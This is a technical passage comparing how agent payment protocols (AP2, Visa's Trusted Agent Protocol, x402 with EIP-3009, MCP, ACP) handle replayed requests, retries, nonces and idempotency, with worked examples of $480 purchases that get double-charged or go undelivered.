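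A single supplier can't reliably count how many times a mandate has been used. Suppose a mandate allows one purchase of up to $480 from any of five suppliers. If each supplier checks only its own records, each can accept the mandate once, for a total of up to $2,400. Whoever keeps the count must see every payment. This could be the firm that stores the buyer's cards and releases a payment credential for each purchase. Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2's sample software leaves this record to the company using it. A signed budget therefore limits total spending only if that company keeps the record accurately.

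### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, addresses a different problem. Online shops block many automated visitors, and the protocol lets a shop recognise an agent that Visa has vetted. The agent signs each web request using an IETF standard for HTTP signatures. The signed material consists of:

- the site's host name and the path of the page
- the times at which the signature was created and expires
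- the identifier of the agent's key
- a nonce
- a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying

Suppose the agent signs a payment request to the supplier's shop at 09:00 and the signature expires at 09:05. The shop finds the agent's public key, verifies the signature, compares the host name and path with the request it received, and checks the signing and expiry times. It then checks its record of recent nonces for the one in the request. A thief who copies the request can't use it at another shop, where the host name would differ, or at the same shop after 09:05. Before 09:05, only the nonce record prevents reuse at the same shop. A firm that filters traffic for the shop, such as Cloudflare, can keep that record instead.

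Payment details, including the amount, are in a separate signed object in the request body, linked to the request by the same nonce. The signature on the request itself doesn't cover the amount.

None of this identifies a retry. As with DPoP, an agent that gets no reply has to sign a new request with a new nonce, because the shop would refuse the old nonce. The shop then receives a valid request from a known agent and may take a second order for $480. To avoid this, the shop also needs an order number or an idempotency key, and could use the protocol alongside ACP for that purpose.

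### x402 and EIP-3009

x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025, lets an agent pay for something over the web without an account. Suppose invoice 1042 is for a data file that the supplier sells this way. The agent requests the file, and the supplier's server answers with HTTP 402 (Payment Required) and the price. The agent's software signs a payment and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server has the payment carried out on a blockchain and returns the file.

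A common form of payment is a transfer of USDC, a digital currency worth about one dollar per unit, under a standard called EIP-3009. The payer signs an authorisation that specifies the payer, the payee, the amount, the earliest and latest times it is valid, and a 32-byte nonce. Anyone can then submit the authorisation to the contract, the program on the blockchain that records USDC balances. The contract moves the money and marks the nonce as used for that payer in one step, so a second submission fails.

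The nonces are normally random, so a stuck payment doesn't hold up later ones as it would with Ethereum's sequential account nonces. The signed data also identifies the blockchain and the contract, so a copied signature is invalid on another chain.

Anyone can query the contract to see whether a given nonce has been used, so the payer can reliably check whether a payment went through. If the latest permitted time has passed and the nonce is still unused in the final record, the payment didn't happen and never will. Few ordinary services guarantee a limit on how late a request can commit.

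However, the contract only ensures that each authorisation pays once, and it has no record of the file. If the server's reply is lost, the supplier has $480 but the agent doesn't have the file. Sending the same authorisation again doesn't help if the server tries to collect the payment, finds the nonce used and refuses. If the software signs a new authorisation with a new nonce, the supplier receives another $480.

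| After the first payment request | Total paid | Copies of the file the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Reply lost, agent gives up | $480 | 0 |
| Reply lost, agent resends the same authorisation, server refuses it | $480 | 0 |
| Reply lost, agent resends it, server returns the stored result | $480 | 1 |
| Reply lost, agent signs a new authorisation | $960 | 1 |
| Two copies arrive together, server delivers before collecting | $480 | 2 |

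To deliver once for each payment, the seller has to store the result with the payment and return it to the same buyer on request. An x402 extension that servers can choose to offer supports this with a payment identifier that the client chooses and repeats, like an idempotency key.

The company could also use a hash of its own identifier for the purchase, such as "invoice-1042", as the nonce, because the contract accepts any unused 32-byte value. If the agent later signed a second payment for the same invoice, the nonce would be the same and the contract would reject the payment. Like any order key, this nonce would also block a legitimate second instalment.

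### The protocols compared

The table describes what each protocol provides when the parties follow it. For the payment protocols, the entries reflect the basic designs described above.

| Protocol | Is a repeated request recognised? | Is a repeated approval refused? | Is the recipient bound? | Who keeps the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Not by a standard key; a tool can ask for its own | Only if the tool server enforces single use | The access token names the tool server; binding the approval to a request is advice | The tool server or the service behind it |
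| ACP | Yes, by the idempotency key | Yes, the payment token is for one use | Yes, to a shop and a checkout session | The shop for requests, the payment provider for tokens |
| AP2 | Only if the receiver records the mandate's identifiers | Only if the receiver records them; budgets also need a history of payments | Yes for a signed cart; an intent mandate may allow several shops | Whoever accepts the mandate; for budgets, someone who sees every payment |
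| Trusted Agent Protocol | No, a retry has a new nonce | An exact copy is refused while the nonce is on record | Yes, to a site and a page | The shop or the firm that filters its traffic |
| x402 with EIP-3009 | Only with the optional payment identifier | Yes, the contract refuses a used nonce | Yes, to a payee, a blockchain and a currency, but not to the item bought | The blockchain for the payment, the seller for the delivery |
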